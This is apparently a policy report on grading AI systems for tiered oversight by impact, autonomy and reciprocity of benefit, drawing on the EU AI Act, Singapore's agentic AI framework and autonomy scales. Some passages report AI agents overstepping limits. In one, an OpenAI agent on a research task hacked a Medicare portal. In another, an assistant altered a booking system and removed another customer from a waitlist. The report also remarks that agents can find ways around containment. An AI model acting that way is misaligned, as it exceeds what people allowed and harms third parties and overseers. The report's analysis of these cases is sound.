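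The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk, for example, but an employer's canteen-planning software isn't.

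### Purpose, exceptions and dates

A provider has some control over its system's classification because it decides what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit this control by taking into account everything the provider publishes about the system, including instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

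For example, a company might sell a general-purpose assistant on the condition that customers don't use it to choose between job applicants. If the company's website shows a manager using the assistant to rank CVs, that condition won't keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. If the company's materials consistently exclude such uses and a customer adapts the assistant for hiring anyway, the customer can take on the provider's duties.

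A system on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
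- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but software that recommends which applicants to interview would not. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation goes beyond preparatory work. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that human involvement alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

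A system that profiles people can't use the exception. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. Scoring someone usually means profiling them, so many of the systems that people worry about most can't use the exception.

A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and must register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can ask to see this documentation.

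The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version had not appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

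The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal record, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Parliament's research service gives a different adoption date, 29 May. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

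The delay happened mainly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the European Union, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider can therefore avoid the duties by releasing a system early and leaving its design alone, even if it sells most units later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

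South Korea also uses a list, but adds a second condition. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a system is "high-impact AI" if it operates in a listed area, such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring or loan screening, and may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. In the EU, a use on the Annex III list is high-risk unless the provider can show that an exception applies, so the provider bears more of the burden when the risk is uncertain. A Korean company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm.

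### Scores compared with lists

A fixed list usually gives more certainty in advance than a score. A Canadian department can read all the questions beforehand but may not know the answers until it has built the system, so it must complete the assessment twice. Small differences in scores also matter more near a cut-off, as the benefit example showed.

Annex III is harder to apply in borderline cases. It doesn't mention private landlords who screen tenants, but it does include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A score that predicts whether someone will pay rent is much like a credit score, and the Act's preamble mentions access to housing as a reason for making credit scoring high-risk, so the tenant-screening score is probably high-risk too. If it is, its provider can't use the Article 6(3) exception, because the score profiles applicants. But a provider could argue that a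 rent prediction is unrelated to credit, and a court might have to decide.

Scores are better than lists at covering new uses, at least in principle. A Canadian official can put a new kind of benefit decision through the same 65 questions, while the EU has to amend its list, Annex III. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but Parliament or the Council can block an addition. Under Article 7, a new use must also fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed.

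Neither method covers the companion chatbot. None of the eight areas includes companionship, so the Commission couldn't add it without new legislation. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so they wouldn't apply to a chatbot that guesses its user's mood from typed messages. The ban on harmful manipulation might apply to a chatbot that exploits its users, but not to one that people come to depend on because they like it. Canada's questionnaire wouldn't apply either, because it is only for systems that make or support administrative decisions.

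People can manipulate both methods. With a score, an assessor can choose the milder of two defensible answers, leave a question uninvestigated or add just enough mitigation to reach 80%. With a list, a provider can describe the system's purpose narrowly or claim that it only does preparatory work. A provider might also try to split a system into parts that look harmless on their own, although Gowling WLG, another law firm, says this would not change the classification under the draft guidelines.

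Manipulation is probably easier to detect when impact is graded by a list than by a score. An inspector can compare a provider's stated purpose with its advertising and with how customers use the system. An inspector checking a score may have to reconstruct dozens of answers using information that only the department has. Canada's requirement to publish assessments helps, because outsiders can challenge individual answers.

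The choice of method should depend partly on who does the grading. A scored questionnaire is reasonable for a government department, which has to publish its answers and has less to gain commercially from a low impact level. A list with checkable exceptions suits a company that classifies its own products and saves money if they stay out of the high-risk category. A regulator could also use a list to decide which systems need a full assessment, with a general clause to cover unforeseen serious harms.

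### Impact grades for the test systems

The impact grades for the three test systems run from 0 to 4. A grade of 0 means no appreciable harm, 1 means small losses that the operator can put right, and 2 means moderate harm that someone can correct quickly. A grade of 3 means a realistic chance of serious harm to individuals, such as losing a home or lasting damage to health, and 4 means deaths or other irreversible harm on a large scale. The grades are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably disagree with them.

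| | Tenant-screening score | Coding agent | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | Low | Usually low, sometimes very high |
| People affected | Many applicants | A few engineers | Potentially many users |
| Likelihood | Moderate | High for small errors | Uncertain, probably low for serious harm |
| Duration | Weeks to years | Hours | Months or longer |
| Reversibility | Partial | Easy | Often difficult |
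| Impact grade | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The tenant-screening score gets a 3 because someone can lose a home over a wrong prediction. The landlord makes the final decision but, with twenty applicants, may never look closely at the one with the lowest score. An applicant can sometimes correct the data, though by then another tenant may have moved in. If many landlords buy the same score, one error could lead to repeated refusals. The harm would be closer to a 2 if only one landlord used the score and many similar flats were available nearby.

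The coding agent gets a 1 because it can damage only the test repository, which the firm can restore from a backup. It often makes mistakes, but the engineers lose a few hours at most. The restriction to the repository counts toward the grade because it defines the use being assessed, even though it is a kind of safeguard and the advice is to grade systems before safeguards. Giving the agent access to the firm's live product would be a different use, so the agent would need a new grade. It would also need one if engineers started adopting its code without reading it, because its mistakes could then reach customers.

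The chatbot is the hardest to grade. Most users will probably enjoy it or get bored with it, but a few may withdraw from other people or rely on its advice during a mental health crisis, when a bad reply could contribute to serious injury or death. It gets a 3 because the worst outcomes are severe and hard to reverse, and a popular product could expose enough people for even a rare harm to happen repeatedly. Averaging the effects over all users would hide this risk and suggest perhaps a 1 or a 2. Good evidence that such harm was extremely rare would justify a lower grade, and evidence of deaths on a large scale would justify a 4.

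## How a system's autonomy is graded

People use "autonomy" for at least four things, and an assessor has to decide which of them to grade:

- acting without a person's approval
- choosing subgoals, the intermediate steps toward a goal that someone else has set
- having a wide range of actions available
- running for a long time between human checks

These often rise together, but a firm can change one without changing the others much. The table compares the coding agent in its test repository with four variations.

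| Version of the coding agent | Acts without approval | Chooses subgoals | Range of actions | Time between checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Test repository | Hours |
| An engineer approves each command | No | Yes | Test repository | Minutes at most |
| The agent follows a fixed checklist | Yes | No | Test repository | Hours |
| The agent can also change the live product | Yes | Yes | Repository and live product | Hours |
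| An engineer reads the log every ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Test repository | Ten minutes |

Giving the agent access to the live product makes it far more dangerous but no more independent of the engineers. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for what an agent's tools let it do, and treat agency and autonomy as two separate ways to control an agent. A rule that already grades impact should also separate them, because wider access raises the impact grade and would be counted twice if it raised the autonomy grade too.

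Approval is the most important of the other three meanings for a tiered rule, because a regulator can require it and an inspector can check for it. Time is harder to interpret, because an agent that makes 1,000 changes in a minute can do more damage between checks than one that makes ten in an hour.

Numbered levels of autonomy long predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents organisations build for themselves, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known successor is the scale for driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. Driving is a single task, and the person who might take over is usually in the car. An AI agent may do dozens of different tasks for someone who is not watching, so newer scales have had to describe the person's role in more detail.

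### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Gemini Deep Research |
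| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent down | The AI Scientist, which automates research |

To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine one agent with the same model, tools and request at every level. The user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user does the searching and reading, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 3, the agent writes a plan, revises it after the user comments, and asks which topics to explore further. At level 4, it displays the plan but doesn't wait for comments, and interrupts the user only for things like a password or approval of its proposed report format. At level 5, it simply delivers the report.

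*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's scale, which names each level after the user's role, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names each level after the AI's role. "Consultant" is level 2 on the Morris scale, where the AI advises a person who calls on it, but level 3 on Feng's, where the person advises the AI. A law that capped agents at "level 3" would need to specify the scale.

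Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests and issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding, for example, a tool that can edit a database. A tiered rule would then use the level the outside body had checked instead of the provider's own description.

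A system's autonomy level is difficult to check. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much freedom it has. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and an agent that never asks for approval completes only 60% of its tasks alone. If it reaches 90% only with a user's advice, the test puts it at level 3. But a careless company could still run it unsupervised, and the agent's mistakes would make it more dangerous than a competent agent at level 5. Certification would therefore also need to test whether the agent stops when it is supposed to.

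Levels 4 and 5 can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval before it can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs none. Level 4 relies on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential, unless the user has listed them beforehand.

### Profiles with several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving scale into six grades of autonomy, from A.0 to A.5. At A.3, a system does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. They combine autonomy with efficacy, goal complexity and generality to make a profile of the system.

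Efficacy is an agent's power to change its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and where it acts (in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world). If each is numbered from 1 to 3, the grades in their matrix follow a simple formula:

efficacy = amount of change + type of environment − 1

An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. The coding agent can make intermediate changes (2) in a closed space that engineers can reset (1), so it scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, or E.2. A robot with the same degree of control over a warehouse (3) would score 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, or E.4.

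The matrix has no clear place for an agent that pays invoices or edits a live database. Such an agent acts directly, without a person in between, but it doesn't handle physical objects. This gap is serious because much of what worries people about current agents involves actions like these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance that needs further work.

Goal complexity describes how an agent chooses subgoals. It ranges from pursuing a single goal directly (GC.1), to breaking goals into parts (GC.3), to setting its own goals (GC.5). One way to estimate it is to count the steps in the plans an agent can reliably carry out.

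Profiles help when two agents share an autonomy grade but need different safeguards. A controller that keeps a furnace at one temperature and an agent that runs a marketing campaign might both work alone under normal conditions. The controller mostly needs a reliable cut-off, while the marketing agent also needs someone to review its plan. But profiles produce too many combinations for a regulator to write duties for each. Even without generality, three dimensions with six levels each give 216 combinations. Efficacy also overlaps heavily with impact, so a tiered rule that uses both needs to avoid counting the same danger twice.

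### Confirmed and delegated actions in medicine

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a scale for clinical AI with five levels, from A0 to A4, but emphasizes one boundary more than the number of levels. The examples in the table are invented and all involve a single hospital product.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows a patient's kidney test results |
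| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a lower dose of a drug |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription and sends it once a doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Lowers the dose itself, within limits that the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment for months and adapts its approach |

At A2, unlike at A1, the system prepares actions that are ready to carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation for each one. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary, because at A3 the system can act without anyone authorising the particular action at the time.

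A hospital's general permission therefore doesn't count as confirmation. If managers decide in January that the software may lower doses by up to 10%, and it lowers a patient's dose in March, nobody has considered that patient's case. At A2, a doctor has a chance to notice that the patient is unusual, whereas at A3 the hospital has to rely on earlier evidence of how the software performs and on being able to stop it. If a doctor authorises fifty prescriptions with one click, the system is nominally at A2, but it's hard to call the confirmation informed or case-specific.

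Liu and Liu grade a task and action within a workflow rather than a whole product. The invented hospital product, for example, operates at all five levels. Grading all of it at A4 would impose the heaviest duties on a screen that displays test results, while grading it by its most common use might miss the few actions it takes alone. An action's level can also change when the software doesn't, for example if a hospital drops the doctor's sign-off at night.

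Under this method, level 4 on Feng's scale also mixes two grades, since an agent at that level asks for approval of some actions (A2) and takes the rest alone (A3).

Each delegated action would need an "automation scope of practice", which would record what the system may do and under what conditions, and an "autonomy safety case", which would set out the evidence for allowing it and the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and they don't treat more autonomy as the goal.

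The method's main drawback is paperwork. A product with 40 functions, used in three departments, could need 120 separate grades. Liu and Liu have not shown that the method is reliable, and want independent evaluators to study whether assessors agree, how much work the method takes and how it affects care.

### Singapore's limits on autonomy

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework guides organisations that deploy AI agents on how much autonomy to give them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

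IMDA counts autonomy among the factors that make harm more likely. An agent that decides every step for itself is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure, so it is more likely to make an error. Other factors, such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records and how easily someone can reverse a change, affect the impact of that harm.

IMDA's framework suggests reducing an agent's autonomy by making it follow a fixed procedure and by requiring a person's approval at certain checkpoints. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Each organisation decides how much remaining risk it can tolerate, and IMDA doesn't set a maximum level of autonomy for each level of risk.

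An updated version from May 2026 includes examples from companies. IMDA reports that Dayos, a business software firm, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- Tier 1, about 60% of requests, includes password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
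- Tier 2, about 30%, includes repairs to failed connections between programs. The agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- Tier 3, about 10%, includes security changes. The agent doesn't touch these.

Dayos grades the task and uses that grade to set the agent's autonomy, rather than grading the agent's autonomy and then choosing safeguards. This order is often more practical for a deployer, which can change an agent's permissions but not what happens if a security change goes wrong.

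The Dayos tiers also depend heavily on the first assessment. Tier 1 includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos counts as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access granted by mistake, but the user will still know whatever they have read. The user who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, and may not object to getting too much access.

The pharmaceutical company MSD uses autonomy to help decide which safeguards an AI agent needs. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions and human oversight. Agents at low levels go through a quick review, those at middle levels need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels may need an architecture review and testing.

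### The argument against full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out the top of the scale altogether. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue as follows:

- The more control people give up to an agent, the more risks to people arise.
- An agent that can write and run its own code beyond preset limits could override human control.
- Giving up all control has no clear benefit.
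- Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
- So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues support the first premise with a review of research and products, organised around 14 values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They find that the risks to safety, privacy and security all grow with autonomy. For example, a developer who decides what code an agent can run can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes new code might create a security breach that the developer never foresaw. For efficiency, benefits and risks both grow. The review is qualitative and doesn't estimate how often harm happens at each level, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but can't show where a threshold should be.

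The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a strong argument for human control over nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for control over an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't spread.

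Feng and colleagues think careful development of a level 5 agent may be justified if the agent cannot affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and call full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned (reliably does what people intend), and its capabilities are significantly limited.

Feng and colleagues also note that a person's involvement can make results worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the user to follow. This is a good reason to take people out of some routine decisions, but not to remove their power to stop the agent, which does little harm when nobody uses it. Feng's level 5 still keeps an emergency off switch.

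The two sides may therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels classes any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include the coding agent in its test repository. Their written definition covers only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude that agent as long as the repository's limits hold. The main question is whether developers can rely on such limits when an agent is good at finding ways around them. If they can't, containment is a poor argument for allowing full autonomy, and the case for a ban is much stronger.

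### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets to study what people let agents do. The first contains sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which researchers can follow a task from beginning to end. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the company had its Claude model, rather than people, classify the data.

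Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds per turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. This median doesn't reflect the longest turns or the habits of experienced users.

| Measure | Lower autonomy or experience | Higher autonomy or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% for new users | Over 40% by a user's 750th session |
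| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions | About 9% for experienced users |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may instead be attempting harder tasks. The figures also don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

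In the customers' data, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures probably overstate human involvement, because Claude sometimes identified it where there was none. Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone.

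Claude also rated actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and the two ratings often diverged. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The ratings are rough, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, but the results support grading autonomy and impact separately.

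Anthropic concludes that governments should ask whether people can monitor agents and step in, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents. Its evidence also comes largely from software engineering, where it says work is unusually easy to test and review. In other fields, intervention may come too late, as when money sent by mistake is already gone. But the data fit a compromise close to Singapore's checkpoints. If fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible, a rule could require approval for those actions but not for most others. This leaves open how well people would perform those approvals.

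It is hard to give a product a single autonomy grade when users can change how autonomously it acts. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval of each action by default, but a user can turn that off. A regulator could grade a product at the most autonomous setting it offers, or have each deployer grade the setting it uses. Grading the most autonomous setting is simpler, but deployers that choose a lower setting would still get the higher grade.

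### Permitted and exercised autonomy

A grade based on a system's settings describes its permitted autonomy, which is what people allow it to do alone. Its exercised autonomy is what it actually does alone. Anthropic found that people often allow agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. An agent can also do things that nobody allowed, which is more dangerous.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agent had been working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident in September, he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI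 agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

The agent's assigned task was health research, which sounds like reading and summarising. An assessor who graded the agent by that task would have had little reason to expect it to break into a government system.

ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes a smaller case in which an AI assistant altered a booking system to reserve gym classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had asked for the result but had not explicitly approved the method, and the customer who lost a place had no say.

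An assessor can reduce this gap by giving credit only for limits that something other than the agent enforces. A prompt telling an agent to stay out of private files works only when the agent follows it, whereas an agent with no password for those files has to defeat a security system to read them. The updated Singapore framework recommends access controls over instructions. Even access controls can fail, as the Medicare case shows, so a deployer also needs logs of what the agent does. The assessor should regrade an agent if there is evidence that it has exceeded its limits.

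### Autonomy grades for the test systems

The following scale grades permitted autonomy and leaves the range of actions to the impact grade.

| Grade | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Retrieves or displays information on request |
| 1 | Makes recommendations or prepares actions, and a person decides on each |
| 2 | Takes single steps alone, in response to a person who can redirect it after each one |
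| 3 | Carries out long tasks alone, but needs approval for consequential steps |
| 4 | Plans and carries out long tasks with no approval along the way |

The tenant-screening score gets a 1 because it evaluates applicants as well as displaying their records, but the landlord decides who gets the flat. If the landlord's software automatically rejected everyone below a certain score, the grade would rise to at least 2, even though the score itself would be the same. The effect is much the same if the landlord always follows the score without looking at the application. A grade of 1 would then understate how much the software decides, and an assessor should record that.

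The coding agent gets a 4 for autonomy because it plans its own work and runs for hours without approval. The engineers review the code only after the agent has finished, so their review limits its impact, not its autonomy. Confining the agent to the test repository also limits only its impact, so it doesn't lower the grade. If an engineer had to approve every command, the grade would fall to 1, even with the same model.

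The companion chatbot gets a 2. Nobody checks its replies before it sends them, which rules out a 1, but each reply is a single step that the user can answer, redirect or ignore. Some assessors would grade it higher, and *Defining AI Agents* gives digital companions as an example of level 3 on the Morris scale, where people and AI work as equals. A 3 would also be reasonable if the chatbot started conversations itself or pursued a plan over several weeks, such as encouraging the user to exercise. Only the user supervises the chatbot, and a user who is lonely or in crisis may struggle to notice that a conversation is doing harm.

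## What reciprocity of benefit means and how it could be graded

Neither an impact grade nor an autonomy grade shows who benefits from a system. Two systems can have the same grades for both, even though one endangers only people who chose it for their own purposes and the other endangers people who get nothing from it. A reciprocity grade would record that difference, but writers on AI use "reciprocity" in at least three ways:

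- fairness between the people who bear a risk and the people who gain from it
- mutual benefit between humans and AI systems
- give-and-take within a relationship, in which each side accepts duties that it could also claim from the other

The companion chatbot raises a different issue under each meaning of reciprocity. Fairness depends on whether users who may come to rely on the chatbot get enough in return or most of the gain goes to the company. Mutual benefit depends on whether the chatbot gives its users what they need and they provide what keeps it running. Give-and-take depends on whether a chatbot and a person can owe each other anything.

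Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, use reciprocity to mean give-and-take. Their example is a business owner who tells a bank to judge a loan application only on its merits. This demand is a real moral claim only if the owner would accept it after swapping places with the bank's employee. Brand and Nannini argue that an AI system can't take part in this give-and-take, because it doesn't share human vulnerability and could never become the applicant. The employee can take part, and so should understand the reasons for a recommendation instead of approving it because "the AI said so".

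This is a good argument for explanations, but a bank could explain a refusal perfectly and the applicant would still not get the loan. If Brand and Nannini are right that no AI system can reciprocate, every system would get the same grade, so the grades wouldn't help sort systems into tiers.

Reciprocity is most usable in an oversight rule when it means fairness between people. An assessor can identify the landlord and the applicant, find out who pays whom, and check what happens to each of them, without deciding whether software has needs or duties. A low grade also suggests remedies, such as compensating applicants or letting them opt out.

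### Mutual benefit between humans and AI

In April 2026, Chakraborty proposed "conditional mutualism" as a model for how humans and AI systems could coexist. The term comes from ecology, where two species may help each other under some conditions and exploit each other under others.

The theory measures how well a person and an AI system suit each other with a compatibility score:

*m* = ½ × (fit between the person's needs and the AI's supplies + fit between the AI's needs and the person's supplies)

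Each fit runs from 0, when the needs and supplies don't overlap, to almost 1, when they have the same mix. Averaging the fits can hide a one-sided exchange, which a fairness grade should reveal. If a person supplies everything an AI system needs and gets nothing useful back, the score is about 0.5, the same as when each side meets the other's needs moderately well. The formula also compares only the mix, not the amounts. Someone who needs equal help with shopping and paperwork would get the same fit from ten minutes of each as from ten hours of each.

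Chakraborty's simulation uses a simpler version of the theory with four variables: human viability (roughly, how secure people's resources are), AI development, governance or social legitimacy, and conflict. The coexistence index is high when the first three are all high and conflict is under control. The domination index measures AI's advantage relative to human viability and governance.

| Scenario | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
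|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

AI comes to dominate if there is no governance. Too much governance prevents this, but AI development stalls and conflict stays higher than under moderate governance. The index of 0.352 is low partly because Chakraborty's definition of success counts AI development as good in itself. A regulator who valued AI development only when it helped people would need a different index.

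Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of starting values for AI development and governance. The model settled into coexistence from 52.5% of them, AI domination from 40.5%, and a state with little benefit from 7.0%. These percentages depend on the starting values and parameters Chakraborty chose, so they aren't probabilities for the real world.

The simulation shows that the theory's assumptions can produce both under- and over-regulation. It can't set policy thresholds, and Chakraborty did not try to estimate real-world parameters. The model doesn't convert an audit or an approval step into an amount of governance, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide how many safeguards are too many.

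### From shared risks to shared benefits

The legal scholar Fletcher (1972) argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that someone who causes an injury should generally pay if the risk they created was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks the victim imposed on them. He calls such a risk nonreciprocal. For example, a pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no danger to the plane, so the pilot should pay if the plane crashes into a house. Two pilots flying near each other create roughly equal risks, so neither should have to pay for a collision unless they were careless.

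Fletcher contrasts this with a reasonableness test, under which victims bear the loss if the activity was worth the risk to society as a whole. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a landowner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. A court applying the reasonableness test might have let the landowner off if the reservoir was useful enough. Under the reciprocity test, the landowner had to pay because the miner had created no comparable danger. If the reservoir had been one of many, each threatening its neighbours, the risks would have been reciprocal.

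Whether risks count as reciprocal can depend on which parties are compared. An applicant for a flat exposes the landlord to a risk of unpaid rent, and the landlord exposes the applicant to a risk of unfair refusal. A landlord could argue that these risks are reciprocal, although losing a month's rent is very different from losing a home. The company that sells the tenant-screening score can't make that argument, because applicants pose no similar risk to it.

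Fletcher's theory is about reciprocity of risk, which can differ from reciprocity of benefit. A frequent flyer who lives near an airport poses no danger to planes, so the risk is nonreciprocal, but she benefits from air travel. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to base liability on nonreciprocal risk. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. If Slavny is right, an assessor should look directly at who benefits and how far people can avoid the risk.

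The philosopher Hansson (2004) gives benefits a central role in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. He starts from a presumption that nobody may expose other people to risk, then considers five conditions that might override it.

| Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| the total benefits to everyone outweigh it | A factory could endanger its neighbours while other people receive most of the gains |
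| it brings that person a greater benefit | Nobody could drive, because driving endangers strangers without helping them |
| it brings that person a greater benefit, or several people bear the same risk under an arrangement that benefits that person | People could exchange only identical risks |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society |
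| that system is also equitable | Someone still has to specify what "equitable" means |

The fourth condition allows people to exchange different risks. For example, you might live near a factory whose product you never buy, while someone far away lives with pollution from making a product you use. The fifth condition, Hansson's own proposal, adds fairness. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, also discusses this condition as an alternative to maximising expected benefit.

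Under Hansson's condition, a company that sells tenant-screening scores would have to do more than show that landlords save more than applicants lose. It would also have to justify exposing those particular applicants to the risk.

### Five checkable questions

A regulator can't easily check whether a whole social system is equitable, so an assessor needs something more concrete. Hermansson and Hansson divide the people involved in a risk into three roles: the risk-exposed, the decision-makers and the beneficiaries. One person can have more than one role. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply this division to nuclear power and list the seven questions that go with it:

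- How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
- Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
- Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
- How far do the people who run the risk decide on it?
- Do they have all the relevant information?
- Are there some whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
- Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

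Two inspectors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the distribution is fair. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that the answer depends on one's moral theory. For a tiered rule, five narrower questions would be easier to check:

1. Who bears the risk?
2. Who gains, and how much?
3. Who decides?
4. Can the people who bear the risk refuse it at a reasonable cost?
5. Does anyone compensate them for harm?

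The question about refusal also covers information, because people can't refuse a risk they don't know about.

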